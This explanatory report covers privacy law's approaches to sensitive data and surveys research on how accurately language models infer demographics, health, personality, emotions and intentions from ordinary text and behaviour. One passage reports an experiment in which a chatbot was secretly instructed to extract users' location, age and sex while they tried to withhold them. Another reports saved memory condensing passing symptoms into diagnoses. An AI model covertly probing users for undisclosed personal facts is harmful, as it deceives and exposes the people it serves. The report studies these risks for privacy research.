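# Privacy rules based on data source and AI that infers mental states

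## What privacy rules attach to and what it means to infer a mental state

Most privacy statutes protect some information more strongly than the rest. Some statutes define this information by its source, such as a hospital or a brain sensor, and others by its subject, such as a person's health or religion. Mental-state inference means using technology to draw conclusions about what someone thinks, feels or intends from data in which that person never stated it. It complicates both approaches. Software can attempt it with brain recordings and heart rates, but also with purchases and chat messages, which the same statutes mostly treat as ordinary. Scholars and legislators disagree about how the law should respond, including whether a rule should apply to the raw data, the eventual decision or a step in between.

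### Personal data and sensitive data

The widest category is personal data. The opening chapter of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *General provisions*, defines it as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable without being named, for example through a location trail or an online identifier. Many US laws used to cover only information already tied to a known person, but that changed with the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and the state laws after it, according to TeachPrivacy, the training company of the law professor Daniel Solove. In October 2026, EU governments settled their position on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus and chose to keep the GDPR's definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Further negotiations could still change it.

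Most privacy laws give extra protection to certain types of personal data, called sensitive data or, in the GDPR, "special categories". Article 9 of the GDPR lists racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. An organisation may not process any of these unless an exception applies, and the best-known exception is the person's explicit consent. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), an article on the belief that AI can infer everything from everything, counts the US, Canada and China among the many other places where privacy law is based on types of information. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) cites a survey in which 17 of 23 jurisdictions required both notice and opt-in consent before anyone processed sensitive data.

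Quinn and Malgieri (2022), in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data*, trace two justifications for giving some data extra protection. One treats the protection as a means of preventing harm. UN guidelines from 1990 cite the danger of "unlawful or arbitrary discrimination", and the explanatory report to the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention adds injury to dignity and intrusion into a person's "most intimate sphere". The other treats the protection as something the law owes people in its own right. Quinn and Malgieri find this view in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights such as *Z v. Finland*, which called for specific safeguards for health data as part of the right to private life.

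Neither answer determines which categories belong on the list, and the actual lists were built up over time. The OECD, which first proposed the concept internationally, conceded that it was probably impossible to define a set of data that is universally sensitive. The Council of Europe's 1981 convention still listed some categories, including racial origin, political opinions, health and sexual life. A 1995 EU directive made a similar list binding on member states. The GDPR added three categories and made the list exhaustive, so any data outside it gets ordinary protection, however intimate.

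### Four things a rule can attach to

A legislature can attach a rule at several points between a sensor reading and a consequence such as a lost job. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) separates three: the inputs and how a system elicits them, the conclusion the system produces, and the use an institution makes of that conclusion. Existing statutes make it worth splitting the inputs further into source (where the data came from) and content (what it reveals), which gives four points in total: source, content, inference and use.

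A source-based rule protects data because of how it was collected or who collected it. The standard American example is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health privacy law, which covers health information only when certain parties hold it. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists them as health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, providers such as doctors and pharmacies that carry out certain transactions electronically, and the "business associates" that handle data for any of these. Anyone else "does not have to comply", and HHS says HIPAA gives it no authority over employers or life insurers. So a psychiatrist's note that a patient is depressed normally falls under HIPAA, while the same sentence in a mood-tracking app she downloaded for herself generally does not. California and Colorado have more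 recently written source-based rules for neural data, which is information obtained by measuring nervous system activity.

A content-based rule depends on what the data reveals about a person. The GDPR, for example, defines health data as personal data related to physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status, whether the data came from a physician, a medical device or anywhere else. A diagnosis is therefore health data in an employer's spreadsheet as well as in a hospital file. The word "reveal" is difficult to apply because someone with the right statistics can infer an illness from a shopping list. European courts have had to decide how broadly to interpret the word.

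A third option is to regulate the act of inferring. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes close to this. It classes emotion recognition systems as high risk, as Magee and colleagues note, and so imposes duties based on what a system does with its inputs, but it covers only systems that work from biometric data. Horiuchi proposes a rule that regulates inference more directly. It would apply once a technical process produces a score, label or other output about an identifiable person and someone presents or treats that output as evidence of how the person thinks or feels. Nobody would have to prove that the output was true or that any harm had followed.

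Use-based rules apply at the end of the chain and depend on what someone does with the data and what effect that has. The GDPR, for example, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that privacy law in general should move in this direction, with protection in proportion to harm and risk, because he thinks a regulator can learn nothing useful from looking at the data alone.

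Statutes mix these approaches, sometimes within a few lines. Colorado's legislature justified protecting neural data by its content, because it can reveal emotions and mental states, but then defined the protected data by its source, meaning how someone measures it.

### States, traits and conditions

A mental state is what a person thinks, feels or intends at a given time. Magee and colleagues divide mental states into cognitive ones (knowing, understanding, thinking), affective ones (emotions and feelings) and conative ones (desires and intentions). A suspicion that the sales figures are wrong is cognitive, irritation with the colleague who compiled them is affective, and a plan to report him is conative. Personality traits, such as conscientiousness or an anxious temperament, last longer and can persist for decades. A health condition such as depression differs from both because a clinician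 can diagnose it against published criteria. Writers on this subject use "mental privacy" to mean a person's control over who has access to their mental states.

The GDPR's list of sensitive data includes health conditions and some thoughts, chiefly settled convictions such as political opinions and religious beliefs, but not emotions, intentions or personality. Magee and colleagues point out that data that would let a company infer someone's emotional state may therefore count as ordinary personal data unless it also bears on a listed category such as health. California's wording leaves a similar gap. Its health category covers information "collected and analyzed concerning a consumer's health", and they think this may leave out eye-tracking data from a virtual reality headset, which companies do not typically collect for health purposes. *PrivacySkills* (2026), a study of how AI agents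 handle personal data, compared four legal frameworks and found that none lists a behavioural profile as sensitive in its own right, although a profile that reveals a protected attribute may be.

The lists probably omit moods more for historical reasons than because anyone judged moods trivial. They grew largely out of worry about discrimination against vulnerable groups, and people who share a passing mood do not form a recognisable group. In 1981, few institutions could have kept a continuous record of anyone's moods, while many held diagnoses. However, the European Commission's proposal for an e-privacy regulation, which Quinn and Malgieri quote, included "personal experiences and emotions" alongside medical conditions among the highly sensitive things that a person's messages may reveal.

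The line between a mental state and a condition is also hard to draw in practice. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual requires at least two weeks of symptoms for a major depressive episode, including several besides low mood. A file entry that reads "low mood, 14 days" is therefore not enough for a diagnosis, but an insurer could easily take it as a sign of depression. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether such an entry reveals health status.

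### Inference, disclosure and the stored profile

When a patient tells her doctor that she feels low, she discloses it, choosing when and whom to tell and knowing what the doctor has learned. An inference is a conclusion drawn from other data, and someone can make one about her without her choice or knowledge. The standard example is the American retailer Target, which, according to Blanke (2022), noticed a pattern among women who bought unscented lotion and then, several weeks later, calcium, magnesium and zinc supplements. The pattern suggested that these customers were pregnant, which they had not told the shop. Blanke quotes the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, who argues that harmful information is "rarely collected information" and that companies more often infer it by combining pieces that look inoffensive.

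Inferences from one person's data can also be about other people. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) used a language model to draw conclusions from participants' phones. Of these conclusions, 8.5% concerned medical conditions and 2.6% mental health conditions. Some conclusions were about people close to the participants, and those people had not agreed to share anything.

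An inference may also be wrong. Horiuchi insists that an employer receives an attribution, a claim about someone's mind, and never the mental state itself. He is wary of the label "mental data" because it makes a guess sound like a fact. But he would still have the law apply to mistaken attributions, because they can keep an applicant from getting the job.

A chatbot may infer from the phrasing of a message that the user is upset, soften its next reply and keep no record. Or it may save the inference to the user's profile, where it can shape replies for months and where the company could pass it on. The term "user model" means whatever an AI system represents about its user, whether in a stored profile or only in its internal activity while it composes an answer.

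California's statute is aimed at stored inferences. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it treats inferences as personal information when they are drawn "to create a profile" of a consumer's psychological trends, predispositions or attitudes. (Sensitive personal information is listed separately, so a psychological profile is not automatically sensitive.) An inference that lasts only for a single reply may never create a profile. The GDPR's concept of processing is broader because it covers using data as well as storing it. In Horiuchi's scheme, duties renew each time someone retains or transmits an inference, and a temporary inference still counts if it guides an immediate action.

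### One woman, four routes

Horiuchi opens with two cases in which an employer receives a score that marks a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The score comes from neural signals recorded by a wearable device in one case and from the applicant's writing and old posts in the other. The two cases may fall under different law even though the accuracy, recipient, decision and storage period are the same. The following example extends these cases to four routes and replaces the single trait with two mental states.

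A woman has been in a low mood for two weeks, and she intends to leave her job. She has told nobody. A company infers both facts by one of these routes:

- (a) an EEG headband, which she wears to improve her concentration and which measures the electrical activity of her brain;
- (b) a smartwatch, which records her heart rate and her sleep;
- (c) her shopping records, in which the weekly groceries have shrunk and a smart jacket and a box of sleeping tablets have appeared;
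- (d) her messages to a chatbot, in which she asks for quick recipes and for help in tidying up her project notes, often at three in the morning, and never mentions her mood or her plans.

Suppose the company reaches the same two conclusions with the same accuracy by each of the four routes, and passes them to her employer. A consumer headband probably could not detect a plan to resign, and in practice the routes would differ in reliability. The example ignores those differences so that only the route varies.

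Existing terms cover different parts of this series. California's definition of neural data covers only the headband, because it excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. Magee and colleagues prefer the term "cognitive biometric data", which adds readings from other sensors on the body and so includes the watch, but probably not the shopping records or the words of the messages. They also cite a wider term, "mental data", for any data that someone can process to infer mental states, which covers all four. The nonbinding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025, also covers non-neural data that allow such inferences, such as heart rate variability and eye tracking.

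HIPAA would cover none of the four routes if the companies are ordinary consumer businesses. All four yield personal data under the GDPR, and her low mood might qualify as health data. Her intention to resign is not on any list of sensitive data, though it may well be what she would most like to keep from her employer.

Her employer learns the same two things in every case and can act on them in the same way, which suggests that her protection should not depend on how the employer learns them. But a headband sits on her body and may be hard to refuse if her employer supplies it, and some devices of this type can also stimulate the brain. A rule about headbands is also far easier to write and enforce than a rule about everything that somebody might use to guess a mood.

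## What models can infer from ordinary text and behaviour

In the example of the woman in a low mood, a company could learn the same things with equal accuracy from a headband, a watch, shopping records or chat messages. In practice, accuracy varies widely, and the case for protecting ordinary data depends partly on how much anyone can learn from it. Language models infer basic facts, such as the country where a writer lives, quite reliably. They also recognise mental health conditions well when someone is already talking about her mental health. They infer personality better than chance, but usually not by much. Results for emotions and intentions are harder to interpret, because it is difficult to establish what a person really felt or planned.

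### How attribute inference works

Attribute inference means predicting an undisclosed fact about a person from that person's text or behaviour. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) gives the example of an online comment about a "nasty intersection" where the writer always gets stuck waiting for a hook turn. Someone investigating the writer puts the comment into a prompt between a fixed opening and ending, which specify the attributes to look for and the format of the answer. The model returns a guess for each attribute, often with its reasoning. GPT-4 guessed Melbourne because drivers there are known for hook turns. A researcher, unlike a snooper, then compares the guess with a true label, such as the city where the writer lives.

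Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, define the attacker's goal as the largest possible number of matches over all users and attributes. Dividing the matches by the number of guesses gives the accuracy:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ I(ŷ = y)

Here ŷ is a guess, y is the true label, I is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of guesses. Some researchers let the model name three candidates. "Top-1" accuracy counts only a match with the first guess, while "top-3" or "any-of-3" accuracy counts a match anywhere in the list.

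An accuracy of 80% can be impressive or worthless, depending on where the labels come from, which guesses are counted, and what the baseline is. Labels may come from the writer, for example through a questionnaire, from readers who judge the text, or from a profile that the researchers had before the text was written. A model that matches readers' labels may still be wrong about the writer, because the readers may be wrong. A model that answers only the easy questions will score well if skipped questions aren't counted. The baseline is the score possible without looking at the text. If two thirds of a sample are men, always guessing "man" is right two thirds of the time.

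Because of this last problem, many researchers report F1, which combines precision and recall. If the task is to find the women in a sample, precision is the share of women among the people the model labels as women, and recall is the share of all the women that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

For scores on a scale, such as extraversion, the usual measure of accuracy is Pearson's correlation, r. It is 0 when predicted and actual scores have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. *Toward Psychoinformatics* explains that an r of 0.40 means the two sets of scores share 16% of their variance (0.40 squared). If both follow a bell curve, a prediction with an r of 0.40 puts someone in the correct half of the population about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

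### The Facebook Likes study and its 85%

The best-known study of inference from behaviour, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 per person. The researchers compressed the table of users and Likes into at most 100 components and used regressions on these to predict each attribute. They took the labels from the volunteers' Facebook profiles, surveys and psychological tests, except for ethnic origin, which they judged by looking at profile pictures. The paper reports many of its results in another measure, the AUC, which writers on privacy often misread. The AUC was 0.95 for telling African Americans from Caucasian Americans, 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men, and 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans, but only 0.60 for whether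 a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen Republican a higher score for being a Republican than it gives a randomly chosen Democrat. The paper's abstract expresses this as correct discrimination "in 85% of cases". Each case is a pair of people, and the test assumes that exactly one of them is a Republican, but readers easily take a case to be one person. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, writes that the researchers could infer party affiliation correctly "85% of the time", and *Toward Psychoinformatics* has a similar phrase.

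For an example of the difference, suppose a model scores nine people, giving higher scores to those it rates as more likely to be Republicans.

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Four Republicans | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Five Democrats | 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

These nine people form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one Republican and one Democrat. The Republican has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. Classifying individuals requires a cut-off score. No cut-off does better than 0.5, which classifies three of the four Republicans and four of the five Democrats correctly, or seven of the nine people (78%).

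In other samples the gap can be larger or reversed, because the AUC doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the groups. Of the Facebook users with a recorded political view, 65% were liberals, so calling everyone a liberal would have been right 65% of the time, with an AUC of only 0.5. When a group is small, like the 4.3% of men whom the researchers labelled gay, a model with a high AUC can still produce many false positives.

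The study showed that pieces of data that look harmless can each reveal a little personal information. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Liked an explicitly gay group. The model relied instead on weaker signals from popular pages, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. A rule that protected only the obviously revealing Likes would have left most of this information available.

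### Basic facts about a writer

Kosinski and colleagues needed a large set of labelled users to train their model, but a decade later Staab and colleagues showed that a general-purpose language model can infer personal attributes without one. They took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and tested nine models on eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the labels and at least one correct guess in three for 95.2%. It was almost perfect on sex and worst on income, at 62.5%. They estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took a 240th of the time.

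These figures depend on labels that the researchers made themselves by reading the comments, with the forum names and, for harder cases, web searches to help them. They kept only the labels of which they were at least "quite certain", and the Reddit users never confirmed any of them. The 85.5% is therefore the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with the researchers about attributes they could work out themselves. None of the eight attributes is a mental state.

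In a more recent study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and reported their own age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages that a language model had flagged as stating such facts outright, then asked Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to infer those facts from the rest. Its weighted F1 score, an average over the groups that counts larger groups more, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always naming the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of a history.

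Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that users who asked technical questions were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. As a result, it found only half of the women, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, and correctly identified none of the users aged 45 or over. A female software engineer in Lahore might therefore avoid having her real traits exposed but be given a false profile, which an advertiser or employer could still act on. Llama 3.3 is no longer among the strongest models, so these scores may understate what a company could do today.

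For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella could also compare chats with searches and viewing histories. The weighted F1 scores were as follows.

| Source | Gender | Education | Religion | Income | Age bracket | Voting preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
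| YouTube viewing | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The scores for gender are the highest, but 174 of the 212 users were men, and answering "man" every time would already give a weighted F1 of about 0.74. On this evidence, a chat history is about as revealing as a search history, though chats were the best source for age, education and voting preference, and searches were the best source for religion and income.

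Researchers have used web browsing as a source for longer. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, a survey of earlier research, describes a study that inferred age, gender, race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 people. A company may not need a long history. *LogToPersona* (2026) presents a method for inferring demographic facts, lifestyle and routines from a single day of phone activity logs, and the method is intended to run on language models on the phone itself. None of these studies tested typing rhythm, meaning the speed and pauses of a person's keystrokes, so their results on what people type and click don't show what can be inferred from how people type.

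People are not good at noticing what a text reveals about its writer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which of eight attributes a model could infer from each. The participants did only slightly better than chance. The texts were synthetic because existing collections of chatbot conversations lack true labels, and the researchers thought that collecting real conversations together with personal attributes would itself raise privacy problems.

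### Health

The most detailed recent test on health also used synthetic text. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) began with 240 profiles from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's National Health Interview Survey, 80 at each of three levels of psychological distress. Each profile had 21 attributes. Nine concerned health, such as diagnoses, counselling and the severity of any depression, and twelve were demographic or economic.

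Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each of these people in a chat with GPT-5.4, which acted as a general-purpose chatbot offering support and did not see the profile. Claude's instructions were to write casually and briefly, treat personal information as private by default, and stay vague about anything that felt too sensitive. A licensed psychotherapist on the team reviewed these instructions. GPT-5.4 then received each finished transcript and made up to three guesses for each attribute it found evidence about.

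The model found evidence on an average of 9 of the 21 attributes per conversation, or 2,166 of a possible 5,040 across all 240 conversations. Where it found evidence, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. As shares of all 21 attributes, including those for which it found no evidence, these figures fall to 33% and 41%. Counting an attribute as exposed if any of the three guesses was right, 239 conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes, and 108 (45%) exposed all six. In the worst case, the model recovered 15 of the 21 attributes, including the person's age, occupation and diagnoses. People in serious distress revealed no more than people with little distress, and longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones.

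The model's first guesses are a better measure of its ability than its top three. Distress has only three levels, so three guesses are bound to include the right one, as Wang and colleagues point out. Three guesses also make it easy to get a yes-or-no question right, such as whether the person is in counselling. On the first guess, the model was much better at recognising a diagnosis or treatment than at judging how someone had been feeling. Accuracy was 94.9% for mental health conditions and 91.9% for counselling in the past year, but 72.8% for the severity of depression, 50.7% for how often the person felt depressed and 39.6% for how often she received emotional support.

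The paper gives no baseline for comparison. The three distress levels were equally common, so a random guess would be right about 33% of the time, while the model was right 64.8% of the time. The baseline for diagnoses could be much higher if most people in the sample had anxiety or depression, so 94.9% may be less impressive than it looks.

Researchers who use synthetic conversations know the full profile behind each text, so they can check every guess a model makes. This lets them show that a current model recovers a diagnosis when the clues are in the conversation, but not how often real people leave such clues. Wang and colleagues compared their synthetic conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions and found evidence on about the same number of attributes (9.0 against 9.1), but on different ones. The severity of depression came up in 86% of the synthetic conversations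 and 27% of the real ones, while the person's sex came up in 25% and 86%. They conclude that their method probably overestimates the exposure of mental health and underestimates that of demographic facts. The real transcripts came without profiles, so they could not check the model's guesses about actual clients.

There are three further reasons for caution. One language model wrote the clues and another interpreted them, and if both associate the same phrases with depression, the task is easier than it would be with human writers. Some of the people Claude played also stated facts outright, so some of what the study counts as recovered needed little inference. All 240 conversations began with someone who wanted to talk about not feeling like herself. The woman who asks a chatbot for quick recipes at three in the morning gives a model much less to work with, so any accuracy measured on those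 conversations would not apply to her.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 real ChatGPT conversations from users in the same four countries and found personal health data in 21.3% of them. A language model did the labelling, and the figure measures what people disclosed, so it is not evidence of accurate inference. The paper's findings on ChatGPT's saved memory are more relevant to inference. Users had not explicitly asked for over 95% of the entries, and the system tended to condense passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. A user who mentions two bad weeks might end up with a stored profile that describes her as depressed, which is an inference even though it began with something she chose to say.

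For purchases, the standard example is still Target's pregnancy predictions. Solove traces the story to a 2012 *New York Times* article by the journalist Charles Duhigg. The article describes a company's internal system, which is weaker evidence than a test that other researchers can examine. Kosinski and colleagues argued that Likes resemble purchase histories, so purchases should allow similar predictions. This is plausible, but they tested only Likes, and their results nearest to health were modest, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.73 for smoking, drinking and drug use.

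### Personality

Researchers have tested personality inference against people's answers about themselves for well over a decade, and most correlations have stayed between about 0.2 and 0.45. These tests usually cover the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Kosinski and colleagues predicted the traits from Facebook Likes, using 54,373 volunteers' answers to a 20-item questionnaire as labels. The correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and lower for the other three traits. A later meta-analysis of social media data, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found average correlations between 0.29 for agreeableness and 0.40 for extraversion.

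Kosinski and colleagues noted that their result for openness was close to the questionnaire's test–retest reliability of 0.50, which is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. They took this to mean that Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the test itself. But a reliability of 0.50 is low, so the similarity reflects the weakness of a short questionnaire as much as the strength of Likes. Every study in this area has the same problem, because even a perfect judge of character would get a mediocre score if the labels were noisy.

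Language models made personality inference much easier but not much more accurate. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 from Facebook posts, and that ChatGPT-4 reached about 0.25 to 0.40 from other written text. In the study of ChatGPT-4, the model's stated confidence poorly predicted whether it was right, so a company could not reliably use that confidence to discard the doubtful guesses and act on the rest.

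Results improve if the chatbot steers the conversation. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) compared chatbots with different instructions. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reports that the experiment had 600 American participants, who also completed a 60-item questionnaire. The average correlation was highest, at about 0.44 to 0.45, when the chatbot was told to assess the user's personality, and lowest when it behaved like an ordinary assistant. Staab and colleagues had earlier run a similar test for demographic facts, with GPT-4 simulating both the chatbot and the users. The chatbot was secretly told to find out each user's location, age and sex, and it was right 59% of the time, although the simulated users were told not to reveal them. For a legislator, this suggests that a system's questions may matter as much as the data it holds.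 Horiuchi's scheme lists the way a system elicits its inputs among the things a rule can address.

The least favourable recent result comes from real interviews. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 on transcripts from 555 American adults, who talked about recent emotional and social experiences and answered a ten-item personality questionnaire in the same session. The best correlation for any questionnaire item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", and the best for any of the five traits was 0.25, for conscientiousness. On the bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.25 puts someone in the correct half of the population about 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts, stayed below 0.10.

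Two other figures from the interviews are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. In most conditions the models came within one point of a person's own rating more than 70% of the time, but the scale runs from 1 to 5, and answering 3 every time would be within one point of everyone who rated themselves 2, 3 or 4. Repeated runs also agreed closely with each other, but if a score was wrong, an employer who ran the same transcript again would probably get the same wrong score. In a later version, Zhu (2025) added GPT-5 Mini and still described the task as challenging.

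*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is more optimistic. The study used commercial models to score recorded streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched participants' self-ratings about as well as other people's ratings usually do, and the researchers encourage wider use of such models in psychological assessment. *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan article about the research, adds that the study relied on self-ratings, did not compare the models directly with friends or family, and did not test whether results differ by age, gender or race.

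The two studies need not contradict each other. A diary or a stream of thought may show more of a person's habits of mind than answers to set questions about a stressful event, and a questionnaire with only two items per trait is a rough standard. How the models are set up also matters. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that agreement with self-reports rose as researchers customised their models, and that models working from instructions alone did worst. The interview study used small or older models working from instructions alone, so its results do not show the most that a determined company could achieve.

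Ordinary chatbot use is the case that matters most for privacy law. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected about 62,000 ChatGPT conversations from 668 users in the US and the UK and trained a model to predict the users' traits. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports accuracy of up to 60%. The strength of that result depends on how each trait was divided into categories. With two equal groups, chance is 50%, and 60% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, in line with the older work. With three equal groups, chance is 33%, so the result is considerably stronger.

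Together, these findings are good evidence that ordinary text and behaviour contain a moderate signal. A signal of this size is useful to an advertiser who shows different messages to millions of people and profits if slightly more of them respond, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular applicant is conscientious.

### Emotions

Emotions can pass within minutes, so the best test of whether a model can infer a writer's emotion would compare its answer with what the writer reported feeling at the time. Researchers more often ask readers which emotion a passage seems to express, because those labels are far easier to collect. A model that scores well against readers' labels interprets text as people would, which may be all a chatbot needs to choose a suitable tone. But if a furious employee writes a polite message, the readers and the model will both judge it calm, and the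 model's answer will count as correct even though it missed her anger.

Long records of behaviour are badly suited to tracking someone's mood from day to day. When Kosinski and colleagues used Likes to predict satisfaction with life, which 2,340 users had reported in a questionnaire, the correlation was only 0.17. They suggested that mood swings had affected the answers, whereas Likes build up over a long period and so may be suitable only for predicting long-term happiness. Messages and searches are timestamped, which makes them more useful than Likes for tracking daily mood.

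In the synthetic mental health conversations, the model's first guess was right 64.8% of the time for level of distress and 50.7% for frequency of depression, the two attributes closest to emotion. These labels are survey answers about a person's general condition and don't record how the person felt when writing a given message. The conversations would also be poor material for testing whether a model can infer feelings from a given message. Wang and colleagues measured how much the emotional tone of each speaker's words changed from turn to turn, and found far less change in the synthetic conversations than in real counselling. The people Claude played stayed in much the same mood throughout, while real clients moved in and out of sadness or anger.

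Companies often don't need to infer users' moods, because users describe them. Zaman and Garimella had a language model sort 1.24 million messages from users' ChatGPT histories before removing anything. It found personal information in 34.5% of the messages. Of those, 11.6%, or about 50,000, concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood. The researchers read a sample by hand and cautioned that a description of fear or detachment does not by itself establish a diagnosis.

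When a company knows that a user feels low, it has often learned this from her own words, which requires no extraordinary technology. Accuracy on messages that openly describe feelings does not show whether the company could detect the same mood in someone who never mentions it.

### Intentions

A researcher can check whether a model has guessed someone's intention correctly by asking the person, who may not want to say, or by waiting to see what she does. Waiting also produces errors, because people abandon plans. For example, a model might correctly infer in March that an employee intends to resign, but she changes her mind in April after a pay rise. A researcher who relies on her employment record will then count the inference as wrong.

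Companies can produce lists of people's intentions without being able to confirm them. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a day of someone's online activity into short statements of what the person was looking for, each with a description based on the log. The data include online marketplace records from MerRec and a collection of AOL search queries, so the method covers purchases and browsing as well as text. Checking a statement against the log can show that it fits the recorded behaviour, but not that the person had the intention, because the same searches may have several explanations. For example, someone who looks up how to write a letter of resignation may be planning to leave her job, helping her brother write his letter or researching a novel.

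Of the attributes that users reported themselves, voting preference is the closest to an intention. Zaman and Garimella inferred it with a weighted F1 of 0.52 from ChatGPT histories and 0.29 from YouTube viewing, and voting preference and income were the hardest attributes to infer across the four sources. The preference was for the 2024 Indian general election, but the researchers collected the data in February 2026. Users had therefore already made their choice and may have discussed it many times since, which should make it easier to infer than a plan that someone has told nobody about.

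The woman's plan to resign would be even harder to infer. The only clues are her request for help in tidying up her project notes, which is in her messages, and the smart jacket in her shopping records. Both could equally mean that she was preparing for a promotion. To measure how often a model gets such cases right, researchers would need the messages and purchases of many employees, including those who tidied their notes and stayed.

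## Protecting signals from the brain and body

Most legislators who have tried to protect people's mental states have started with the brain. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, several US states have since added neural data to their privacy laws, and UNESCO's member states adopted an international standard in November 2025. The state laws are source-based, meaning that they protect a recording because someone obtained it by measuring the nervous system. There are good reasons for such rules, and the best is that people cannot edit what a sensor picks up from their bodies. But most of these reasons also apply to other data, and both the laws and the best-known proposal for widening them leave out moods that a company infers from plain writing.

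### The case for protecting neural data

*Mental privacy*, by Łukasz Szoszkiewicz and Rafael Yuste, makes the fullest case for protecting neural data. Szoszkiewicz works in a law faculty, and Yuste is a neuroscientist who co-founded the Neurorights Foundation, a US organisation that campaigns for laws to protect it. They call neural data "uniquely sensitive" because it can reveal memories, emotions and health conditions and may help to forecast behaviour. Neural signals also reflect subconscious and involuntary activity, so a recording can expose things that the person does not recognise. The laws passed so far define neural data in broadly similar terms, as information from measuring the nervous system, and Szoszkiewicz and Yuste see this as a growing consensus.

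They also appeal to human rights. International law treats freedom of thought as absolute, so a government may not override it even for a good cause. If thought is inviolable, they argue, the data "that can be used to infer it" should be inviolable too.

The Neurorights Foundation reviewed the user agreements of thirty firms that sell neurotechnology directly to consumers. Twenty-nine kept unrestricted rights to access their customers' neural data, and none adequately explained how sensitive the data was. Consent also tends to cover too much. For example, someone who agrees to a recording during her morning meditation may have authorised the headset to log signs of anxiety for the rest of the day.

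UN Secretary-General António Guterres also asked states, in an August 2026 report, to give neural data the highest level of legal protection and to ban coercive uses of neurotechnology in the justice system, such as brain-based lie detection. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) notes that his recommendations do not bind governments. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), one risk raised in the report is that recordings from a gaming headset could be used as evidence in court.

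### Do the reasons single out the brain?

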